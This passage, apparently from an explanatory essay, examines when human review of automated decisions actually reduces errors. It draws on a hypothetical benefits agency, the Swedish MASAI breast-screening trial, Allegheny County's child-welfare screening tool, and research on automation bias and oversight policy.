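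Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure whether people make better decisions in one set-up than in another. They base their list of failures on ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups and on earlier research, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

They also observe that none of the common designs for human involvement that another team catalogued lets a person abandon a task without correcting it. A caseworker can often see that an income of €21,000 a month must be wrong without knowing the right figure. Like the contractors who label old files, she needs a third option, in her case a button that sends the file for investigation.

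### Discretion and the claimant with two incomes

Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, argue that people still have discretion, the freedom to decide how to apply a rule, after a system is automated. This discretion is concentrated at points of uncertainty, where the rules do not settle what to do. They take the idea from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French industrial monopoly whose factories had rules for almost everything except breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and their considerable say over how and when to do so gave them power that the rules had not granted.

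Pääkkönen and colleagues find the same pattern in studies of automated systems. In Los Angeles, software ranked homeless people for housing by their answers to a standard questionnaire. Virginia Eubanks, who investigated the system, found that staff at different agencies recorded answers differently, partly because of applicants' attitudes, so the people who entered the data influenced the ranking. On crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where software accepts or rejects finished tasks, workers privately ask one another which answers will be accepted.

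Suppose a claimant's payroll record shows €1,400 for March, when she worked a lot of overtime, and her tax record shows an average of €1,150 a month. The limit for the supplement is €1,250 of "regular monthly income", but the rules do not define "regular". Pääkkönen and colleagues would give somebody discretion over her case, and a caseworker seems the obvious person.

An applicant whose income records conflict may never reach a caseworker. The software needs one income figure to calculate a score, so a programmer has told it to use the most recent record. It uses €1,400, gives her a score of 12 and sends a refusal. If 2 per cent of the 40,000 applicants have a conflict like this, the programmer's rule decides 800 cases a year, though the programmer may have regarded it as a technical detail.

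Other people have some discretion too. A payroll clerk at the claimant's employer could have recorded the overtime as a separate bonus, which the software might ignore. If the claimant learns that the latest month counts, she could wait and apply in May. Waiting would resemble what the crowdworkers do and would favour applicants who know how the software works.

The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Somebody's judgement fills the gap in the rules, but that person may never see the case, because software produces an output whether or not the rules justify one. If the agency wants a caseworker to decide, it has to program the software to refer every file in which two income records fall on opposite sides of the limit.

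Pääkkönen and colleagues wrote about fixed rules and trained classifiers, which cannot reflect on a new kind of case at the moment of decision. A current language model could probably read both records, detect the conflict and draft a question to the employer. This would help establish the facts, but it would not give the model any authority to decide whether overtime is regular income.

They suggest that designers should preserve some of these uncertain points so that people can adapt the system to unexpected cases, but they present this as a research idea, not a tested recommendation. The Los Angeles example is a reason for caution, since staff there used their discretion partly to judge applicants' attitudes. Another suggestion, recording who entered each answer, would help with this problem because an analyst could see whether some staff consistently produce higher scores than others.

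### A rule for referring cases

A deferral rule specifies when the software should pass a case to a caseworker. The agency can derive one by comparing the expected cost of each option. Let m be the probability that the software decides a particular case wrongly, and h the probability that a caseworker would. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of a review.

If the software decides, the expected loss is mL. If the caseworker decides, it is hL, and the agency also pays c. It should therefore refer the file when

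mL > hL + c

Dividing by L gives m > h + c/L, where m is the machine's error rate. With a loss (L) of €500, a review cost (c) of €10 and a human error rate (h) of 4 per cent, the threshold is 0.04 + 10/500 = 0.06, so the agency should refer files on which the machine's error rate is above 6 per cent. At exactly 6 per cent, both options cost €30. At 10 per cent, the machine's expected loss is €50, so a review saves €20.

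The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs €100, the agency should refer a file only when the machine's error rate exceeds 14 per cent. If it costs €2,000, the threshold falls to 4.5 per cent.

The agency can also use the rule to check its cut-offs of 20 and 80. If the score is an accurate percentage, one in five households scoring 80 does not qualify. The software pays all households with that score, so it is wrong 20 per cent of the time, far above the 6 per cent threshold. With these costs, caseworkers should review every file scoring between 6 and 94. The agency's narrower band would make sense if caseworkers were wrong on 18 per cent of files, or if the agency had too few caseworkers.

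When there are too few caseworkers, the agency should rank files by the expected gain from a review, which is (m − h)L − c, and work down the list. Suppose that one caseworker has time for two of these five files:

| File | Machine error | Human error | Loss from a mistake | Expected gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting income records | 30% | 28% | €500 | €0 |
| Recent change of address | 15% | 4% | €500 | €45 |
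| New employer | 12% | 4% | €500 | €30 |
| Large family | 8% | 4% | €2,000 | €70 |
| Routine renewal | 5% | 4% | €500 | −€5 |

She should take the large family and the change of address, for a total gain of €115. If the software sent her the files it was least sure about, she would get the conflicting records and the change of address, and the gain would be €45. The conflicting records are almost as hard for a person looking at the same two figures as they are for the software.

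That changes if she can find out more. Suppose a call to the employer reduces her error rate on this file to 3 per cent and raises the cost of the review to €40. The expected gain is now €95, the highest on the list. But if the call makes the review take 40 minutes instead of 10, she gains about €2.40 a minute, compared with €7 for the large family and €3 for the new employer. When time is her main constraint, she should generally rank files by gain per minute, which puts the review with the call behind three shorter ones.

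The human error rate in the formula must therefore be the rate for that kind of file, with the information and time the caseworker will have. It must also account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. A caseworker who nearly always agrees with the software has nearly the same error rate as the software, so the review gains almost nothing.

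### When the machine's confidence is wrong

In practice, the software has to estimate its own error rate, and the rule can be no more reliable than that estimate. Suppose it estimates a 5 per cent chance of error on each of 10,000 files. No file exceeds the 6 per cent threshold, so the software refers none of them. The agency later finds 500 mistakes, which is the number the estimates implied.

However, 9,000 of the files belong to employees and 1,000 to self-employed people, whose income the software often misreads. It makes mistakes on 180 of the employees' files (2 per cent) and 320 of the self-employed files (32 per cent). The mistakes on self-employed files cost €160,000, whereas having caseworkers review those files would have cost €30,000, including the caseworkers' own mistakes. The reported confidence was right on average, but the rule did not send the files that most needed review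 to caseworkers.

Underestimating the software's accuracy is usually less harmful than overestimating it. If the software reports a 20 per cent error rate on files where the true rate is 3 per cent, each review costs €10 and slightly increases the risk of a mistake. But these files also move up the queue and take reviewers' time from files that need it.

Ranking can make overconfidence harder to discover. Files that the software wrongly rates as safe go to the bottom of the list, where caseworkers do not see them and so cannot report the mistakes. Files with incorrectly linked records are especially likely to end up there. If the software has linked a claimant to the steady salary of a stranger with a similar name, its confidence may be very high, and its conclusion may even be correct for that salary. A random sample can find such files because it does not depend on the software's confidence.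 Among 100 self-employed files, a reviewer would expect about 32 mistakes instead of five.

Some cases have no usable error rate. Pääkkönen and colleagues distinguish risk, where one can assign probabilities to the outcomes, from uncertainty, where one cannot. If parliament creates a new allowance for carers, the agency will have no past decisions from which to estimate how often the software gets these claims wrong. The agency could sensibly refer every claim for the allowance to a person until it has enough results to calculate a rate.

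### One reader or two: breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a related rule on more than 100,000 women. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists. The trial used software to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Unlike the benefits agency's software, the software in the trial never made the final decision alone.

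Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women at four Swedish screening sites to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Mammograms that the program failed to score went through standard double reading.

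The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were instructed to read the image before switching on the marks. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists, and radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, reported a safety analysis after about 80,000 women had taken part. It shows how unevenly the cancers were spread across the scores in the AI group:

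| Risk score | Radiologists | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Another 306 mammograms had no score. The figures show why a second reader is more useful for mammograms with high scores. Suppose, for illustration, that a second reader finds one more cancer for every ten that screening finds anyway. She would find an additional cancer in roughly every 140 mammograms scored 10, but only one in every 50,000 scored 1 to 7. The score measures the risk of cancer, not the chance that the first reader will miss it, but it is a reasonable substitute because a second reader can only find a missed cancer if there is one.

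*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for all participants. Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. False positives, where a recalled woman turned out not to have cancer, were almost equal at 772 and 765. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2 per cent fewer than the control group's 109,692, but the researchers did not measure the hours saved.

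The developers calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would receive each score, but only 7.2 per cent scored 10. The AI group therefore had 3,800 double readings instead of about 5,300. The trial's results were still good, but the shortfall shows that a fixed cut-off does not guarantee a fixed workload when the software is used on a new population. For the highest-risk 1 per cent, the researchers set the cut-off from scores observed in the screened population, and 1.2 per cent of mammograms exceeded it.

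Radiologists had instructions to recall women in this top group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of them, so they did not simply approve whatever the software flagged. It is harder to tell how much a low score influenced them. The designers showed radiologists the scores hoping to make them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. If an image showing cancer received a low score, only one radiologist would read it, and the score would give that radiologist some reason to expect no cancer.

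For this reason, the most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

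The trial was designed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher with AI, and it narrowly did so. The AI group's rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This supports the conclusion that the new method is not much worse on this measure, but does not establish that it is better. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers as acknowledging that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

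Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because the AI group had more cancers in total. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group, with interval cancers included in the totals. Two randomly chosen groups of nearly equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer in the interval afterwards. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be ones that radiologists would otherwise have found at a later screening, when they were larger. Others might never have caused harm, and some of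 the difference could be chance.

Hernström and colleagues provide some reassurance on this point. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are the most likely to be harmless. The next rounds of screening should provide better evidence, because radiologists should find fewer advanced cancers in those rounds if they are now finding dangerous ones earlier.

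Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI group and 40 in the control group. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that the software scored this type of cancer too low, a problem that an overall average would hide.

The AI group in the trial had the risk scores, the marks and the new rule for second readers all at once, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The results also come from one screening centre, where most of the radiologists were experienced and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. The trial did not test what happens when a clinic adopts the rule but lets trainees do the single readings.

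Other researchers have used AI to add human attention instead of reducing it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the software's results. If the software's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the first judgements from the software's influence, but keeping both readers gives up the main saving in the Swedish trial.

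Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, and quotes Lång as saying the technical requirements are fairly low. Lång and colleagues had earlier said that clinics would need to monitor the software's performance, and warned that radiologists might rely on it too much over time. The trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. The researchers are keeping the mammograms to run later versions on the same images and compare the results with the known outcomes. A region that installs a newer version would need to check how many of its own mammograms score 10, since that determines how many women get a second reader.

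## What makes a human check effective

The usual argument for adding a human check to an automated system assumes that the system makes errors, that a person can recognise them, that this person has the time, information and authority to act, and that their interventions correct more cases than they spoil. If all four assumptions are true, adding the person reduces harm.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but any of the others can fail on its own. A caseworker at the benefits agency might not notice that a refusal is wrong. She might notice but be unable to stop it, or she might stop it along with five correct refusals. Evidence that reviewers can spot errors is therefore not enough to show that reviewing helps.

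### Recognising an error

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. For example, a caseworker refuses an applicant because the screen shows an income of €2,100, although a payslip in the file shows €1,200. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI software. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Their choices became less accurate when software gave a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

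Both results concern cases where the software was wrong. Software that is usually right can still improve average results, as the Swedish screening trial suggests, while making doctors worse at the cases where a human check matters most.

A study of London police officers using live facial recognition found a similar result outside the laboratory. The officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were (cited in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

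However, a high rate of agreement with the software does not prove automation bias. An external audit found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it just as often. The figure is worrying only if the officers also agreed with the system when it was wrong.

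People can also trust software too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the evidence on algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. The paper points out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle know the answer, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts, such as which students will succeed, where everyone makes mistakes. A result from one kind of task may not carry over to the other.

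The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that an organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this task impossible, and it does seem close to impossible if the operator and the computer work from the same information. But a reviewer who has information the software lacks does not have to be better than it at everything.

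### Child-welfare screeners and the wrong scores

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can use such knowledge comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at its child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of neglect or abuse for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk assessment tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

The tool uses public records to estimate two probabilities for each child: that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and that somebody will report the child again. It converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker also sees a "mandatory screen-in" label. Despite the label, workers can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

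A fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from the wrong inputs. The correct records were still in the county's data system, where workers could look them up. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate and those already part of an open investigation. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

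| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports with a "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Reports with the label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |

The workers were good at recognising scores that were too low. They screened in about the same share of reports that should have had the label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but too low, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations, compared with 15 per cent of other investigations in that band.

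This was not because the workers ignored the tool. They screened in about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Afterwards they screened in 71 per cent of the reports that met the criterion for the label, up from 58 per cent.

The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers screened in 57 per cent of the reports that had the label by mistake, only nine percentage points below the 66 per cent for all labelled reports. The gap between mislabelled and correctly labelled reports must be somewhat larger, since the 66 per cent includes both. Some of the mislabelled reports may have deserved an investigation because of what the caller said, so the 57 per cent is not an error rate.

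De-Arteaga and colleagues' recalculation is also an imperfect standard. Records change as a case develops, for example when investigators identify a different perpetrator, so a few recalculated scores may reflect facts that nobody knew at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this had little effect. They also define a "wrong" score as one that differs from what the same model would have produced with the right data, so their study provides much less evidence about whether workers can detect mistakes in the model itself.

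De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers succeeded. They had heard the call, could open the original records and had time to do so. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores, which may have encouraged workers to look at the records themselves.

Virginia Eubanks, who also investigated the county's tool, was less reassured. She described caseworkers who were tempted to adjust their own estimates of risk to match the score. Both accounts could be true, since workers who resist a badly wrong score may still move their estimates towards one that is slightly wrong. The workers also appear to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault they had in common.

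De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a Maryland study in which people, not software, had miscalculated sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. So the same group of people may catch mistakes in one direction much more reliably than in the other.

### Four conditions and a two-minute file

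Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person is effective at oversight if and only if they meet four conditions.

The benefits agency can use these conditions to assess a job it is planning. A caseworker will have two minutes per file, or 225 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Her screen will show the score, the recommended decision and one income figure. To change the decision, she will have to fill in a form that takes three minutes.

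| Condition | What it requires | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | She can change the decision, but the form takes longer than she has for the file |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | She sees an income figure but has no time to check whose it is |
| Self-control | She can choose any available action and carry it out | Her attention may be good in the morning and poor by the 180th file |
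| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce risk, with due regard for other people's interests | She may want to be fair, but her manager counts finished files |

Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure mainly threatens epistemic access, and in extreme cases causal power as well. They distinguish real options from pseudo-options, which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. The caseworker's form is a real option, but if she uses it, she has to hurry through the next file.

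How the agency distributes any extra time matters too. If it reduced her quota to 200 files, she would gain 50 minutes a day. Spread evenly, that would add 15 seconds per file, not enough to check anything. But if a proper investigation takes an extra ten minutes, she could instead investigate five suspicious files a day. She needs the freedom to spend two minutes on most files and twelve on a few.

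Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave the conditions vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different kinds of control. This is reasonable, but the conditions rely heavily on the word "sufficient". The caseworker has sufficient knowledge if she knows enough to reduce the risk, and the agency may not be able to tell whether she does until it has counted her mistakes. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying why a check will fail than for showing that it will work.

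The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopts these conditions with one significant change, replacing self-control with agency. Agency means that operators must be able to override a decision when appropriate. This largely repeats the requirement of causal power and leaves out attention, although the EDPS discusses attention elsewhere in the same briefing.

EDPS also lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed, most of them with a case in which the assumption proved false:

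| Assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to recognise some serious conditions |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong |
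| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that set English exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the aircraft's nose down |
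| Operators have suitable means of overriding the system | Some managers in Polish job centres forbade advisers to change the software's classifications |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations made clinicians' choices worse when the recommendation was wrong |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
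| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police reportedly lacked training in a risk tool for partner violence |
| Operators are able to do the task | The operator of Uber's self-driving test car was not watching the road before it killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, under pressure to issue debt notices quickly, often did not review them properly |

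These cases do not show how often each assumption fails, and several of the failures had more than one cause. The Polish advisers, for instance, also had too many clients and too little training, so permission to override the software might not have helped much by itself.

Many of these failures start with someone other than the operator. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes oversight as the work of an organisation. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science conference centre. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both this framework and the four conditions.

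The framework distinguishes a task layer from an oversight layer. In a hospital, the task layer might consist of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, the radiologists who use it and the rules they follow. The oversight layer would include a senior radiologist who audits their diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for changes in the software's performance, and the time and equipment these two have for the work. One person can work in both layers. For example, a radiologist who corrects the software's report on a patient is also overseeing the software.

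Gaube and colleagues also differ from Sterz and colleagues in measuring effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, a caseworker could meet all four conditions and still be of little use, for example if the agency ignores her reports that payroll records keep ending up in the wrong files.

### When the reviewer wants something else

Fitting intentions are probably the hardest of the four conditions for an organisation to arrange. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS describes, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with AI recommendations. The researchers used two AI systems, one designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when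 nobody had told them to.

A reviewer who is free to overrule the software may not use that freedom to make decisions fairer. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who has to invite the strongest candidates for interview and also correct any unfairness in the software's ranking. If she can only correct it by inviting someone who appears weaker, she cannot do both jobs well.

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses the conflict between a strategic decision-maker, who chooses an algorithm to achieve certain goals for society, and a practical decision-maker, who reviews its recommendations and decides what happens to each person. If the reviewer can change any decision, the strategist has no control over whether the goals are met. If the reviewer may change only a limited share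 of decisions, the strategist can still choose the wrong algorithm by failing to allow for those changes.

Reviewers can have a great deal of power even if they may change only a small share of decisions. Suppose that an employment service has 1,000 clients and 100 places on a training course. Its directors want to help the long-term unemployed, and the software gives this group half of the places. Advisers may change up to 50 of the 1,000 decisions, or 5 per cent. If they think the course is wasted on people who have been out of work for years, they can replace 25 long-term unemployed clients with 25 others. This uses all 50 changes and halves the number of long-term unemployed people on the course.

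The advisers may be acting in good faith. Tschiatschek and colleagues emphasise that reviewers often do not know what the strategist wants to achieve. An adviser who believes the aim is to get as many people as possible into work will make different changes from one who knows the course is for a particular group. Telling advisers the aim would remove this misunderstanding, but not a disagreement about who should get the places.

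The advisers may also be right. The directors may have chosen a poor goal, or an adviser may know that a client cannot attend because she looks after a sick parent. Tschiatschek and colleagues define success by the strategist's values, so their model counts every departure from those values as a loss. But the benefits agency would want its caseworkers to depart from the directors' wishes if they were unlawful.

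### When corrections create more errors

A reviewer who can recognise errors, has enough time and wants to do the job well can still increase the number of mistakes. Suppose software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of the errors and misses 40, but she also wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct outputs. This adds 198 errors, so the total rises from 100 to 238.

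Catching more errors would not be enough to make the reviewer's check useful. If she caught all 100 errors but still overturned 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct outputs, 198 outputs would be wrong at the end, almost twice as many as without her. If she caught 60 per cent of the errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 60 correct outputs, or about six in every thousand, to reduce the total number of errors.

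In general, let e be the software's error rate, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. A review reduces the number of errors when

ed > (1 − e)f

The left side is the share of all outputs that she corrects, and the right side is the share that she spoils. The same reviewer can be harmful or very useful depending on the software:

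| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 |
| 3% | 300 | 120 | 194 | 314 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 580 |

A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of the software's errors and spoils 2 per cent of its correct results will introduce as many errors as she removes when the software is wrong about 3.2 per cent of the time. This is one reason for a deferral rule, which gives her a smaller group of files with a higher error rate. If the software made 100 errors in 10,000 files and she saw only 500 files, of which 50 were wrong, she would correct 30 and spoil nine, reducing the total number of errors from 100 to 79.

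Wrong refusals may also matter more than wrong payments. If the 60 errors the review corrected were wrong refusals and the 198 it introduced were overpayments, the review would be worthwhile as long as each wrong refusal mattered more than 3.3 times as much as each overpayment.

Green cites examples of harmful overrides. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increases detention. They also often treat Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score. Some overrides may be justified, since a judge may know something that the score leaves out, but the racial difference is hard to explain that way.

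Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination may well still have done better than the person alone, but worse than the AI alone.

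Reviewers can also get worse as the software improves, because a more reliable system gives its operators less reason to watch it and makes its failures harder for them to notice. Some philosophers call this the control problem. It arises partly because attention lapses. Bainbridge cited evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills they no longer use, and may come to assume that the system never fails.

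Better software can therefore lead to worse results for a time. Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 files wrong and an alert reviewer catches 70, leaving 30 errors. A new version gets only 50 wrong, but the reviewer now trusts it and catches just ten, leaving 40. If a later version gets ten wrong and the reviewer catches none, ten remain. Although these figures ignore correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, they show why the problem is worst with software that is good but not yet excellent.

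Complacency matters much less if software is significantly better than human experts, because the experts would rarely have improved on its output. Some who take the control problem seriously conclude that organisations should generally not use automated tools for high-stakes decisions until the tools are that good. Another solution is to divide the task, automating only the parts that software does almost perfectly and giving a person sole charge of the rest. An obviously unreliable tool can also be acceptable as an aid, since people stay alert when they expect it to fail.

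The exception for software that is "better than human experts" should be applied carefully, because that claim is usually about average performance. An average can hide poor results for a particular group, such as the self-employed applicants whose income the agency's software often misread. The agency would still need a person to review those applications, and it would have to be someone who had not spent the past year approving every case.

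### Measures that help reviewers

Reviewers can decide a case before they see the software's answer. Otherwise, as Sterz and colleagues explain, the answer anchors them: someone who has just seen a high risk score will notice evidence that fits it and overlook evidence that does not. Green cites two experiments in which measures of this kind improved the results of people working with algorithms. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first partly counters anchoring, but also makes them like the system less. The method also takes more work, since the reviewer has to do the whole job herself. The agency might reserve it for refusals.

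Training can help if it includes examples of the software failing. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. Green accepts that training can reduce the bias but stresses that it does not eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the system.

Research on explanations has produced conflicting results. According to a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by the EDPS, explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. But the clinicians choosing antidepressants did worse with simple explanations of wrong advice. Green also cites a study in which making a model more transparent reduced people's ability to detect its mistakes.

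One possible reason is that some explanations are easier to check than others. If the benefits software reports that it refused an applicant because a payroll record from a factory in another city shows €2,100 a month, the caseworker can ask whether the applicant has ever worked there. If it reports only that income contributed 40 per cent of the score, she learns something about the model but has nothing to check against the file.

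Software can also narrow the options and leave the choice to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique called conformal prediction, in which a program returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. A person chooses from the set unless it has only one answer, in which case the software decides. On certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person had to choose from this set. The restriction prevents some bad overrides, but it also prevents the person from giving the right answer when the set does not include it.

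Airport security uses a different method, called Threat Image Projection, to keep screeners alert. The program inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, then tells the screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends this as a model for other kinds of oversight, but gives no figures for its effect. The benefits agency could add some files with known mistakes and some known to be correct to a caseworker's queue. It would then measure how often she catches errors and how often she overturns correct decisions, the two rates needed to tell whether her reviews do any good.

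A second reviewer can also help. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which one person checks another's decision, from parallel review, in which two people judge the case without knowing each other's answers. Parallel review prevents the first judgement from influencing the second, but doubles the work.

A sequential check can take much less work if it covers only overrides. In the earlier example, the reviewer overturned 258 of the 10,000 outputs, 60 of them rightly and 198 wrongly. Suppose a second officer examines those 258 and approves 90 per cent of the correct changes and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 54 corrections and about 20 new errors, so the total number of errors falls from 100 to about 66 instead of rising to 238.

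However, people may stop proposing changes if each one needs approval. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that having to explain decisions can make reviewers more attentive, but that if they have to file a report only when they overrule the software, some will let a wrong output stand. The agency could reduce this problem by also asking reviewers to explain a random selection of the decisions they left unchanged.

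### Green's objection and his alternative

Green thinks that governments adopt worse systems, and defend them more easily, because a person is there to check the results. This would contradict another assumption of the usual argument, that adding a reviewer changes nothing else.

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve the outputs without looking at them. Others require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines it. He concludes that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what any of these policies expect of them.

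He therefore thinks that such policies create a false sense of security. If an algorithm is so inaccurate that officials must often overrule it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If it leaves out something essential to the decision, adding a person is a poor remedy, because people tend to give more weight to the factors it emphasises.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court relied on judges to use their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the program can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no point in using it if it must change none.

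Reviewers can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The companies behind the technology also blamed its operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives could have been more careful, but they had not decided to buy the system.

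Green's objection would remain even if reviewers made no mistakes. An officer who corrected every false match would make facial recognition more accurate, but someone who objects to police tracking people through a city would still have at least as much reason to object. The officer's corrections might even make the system harder to oppose.

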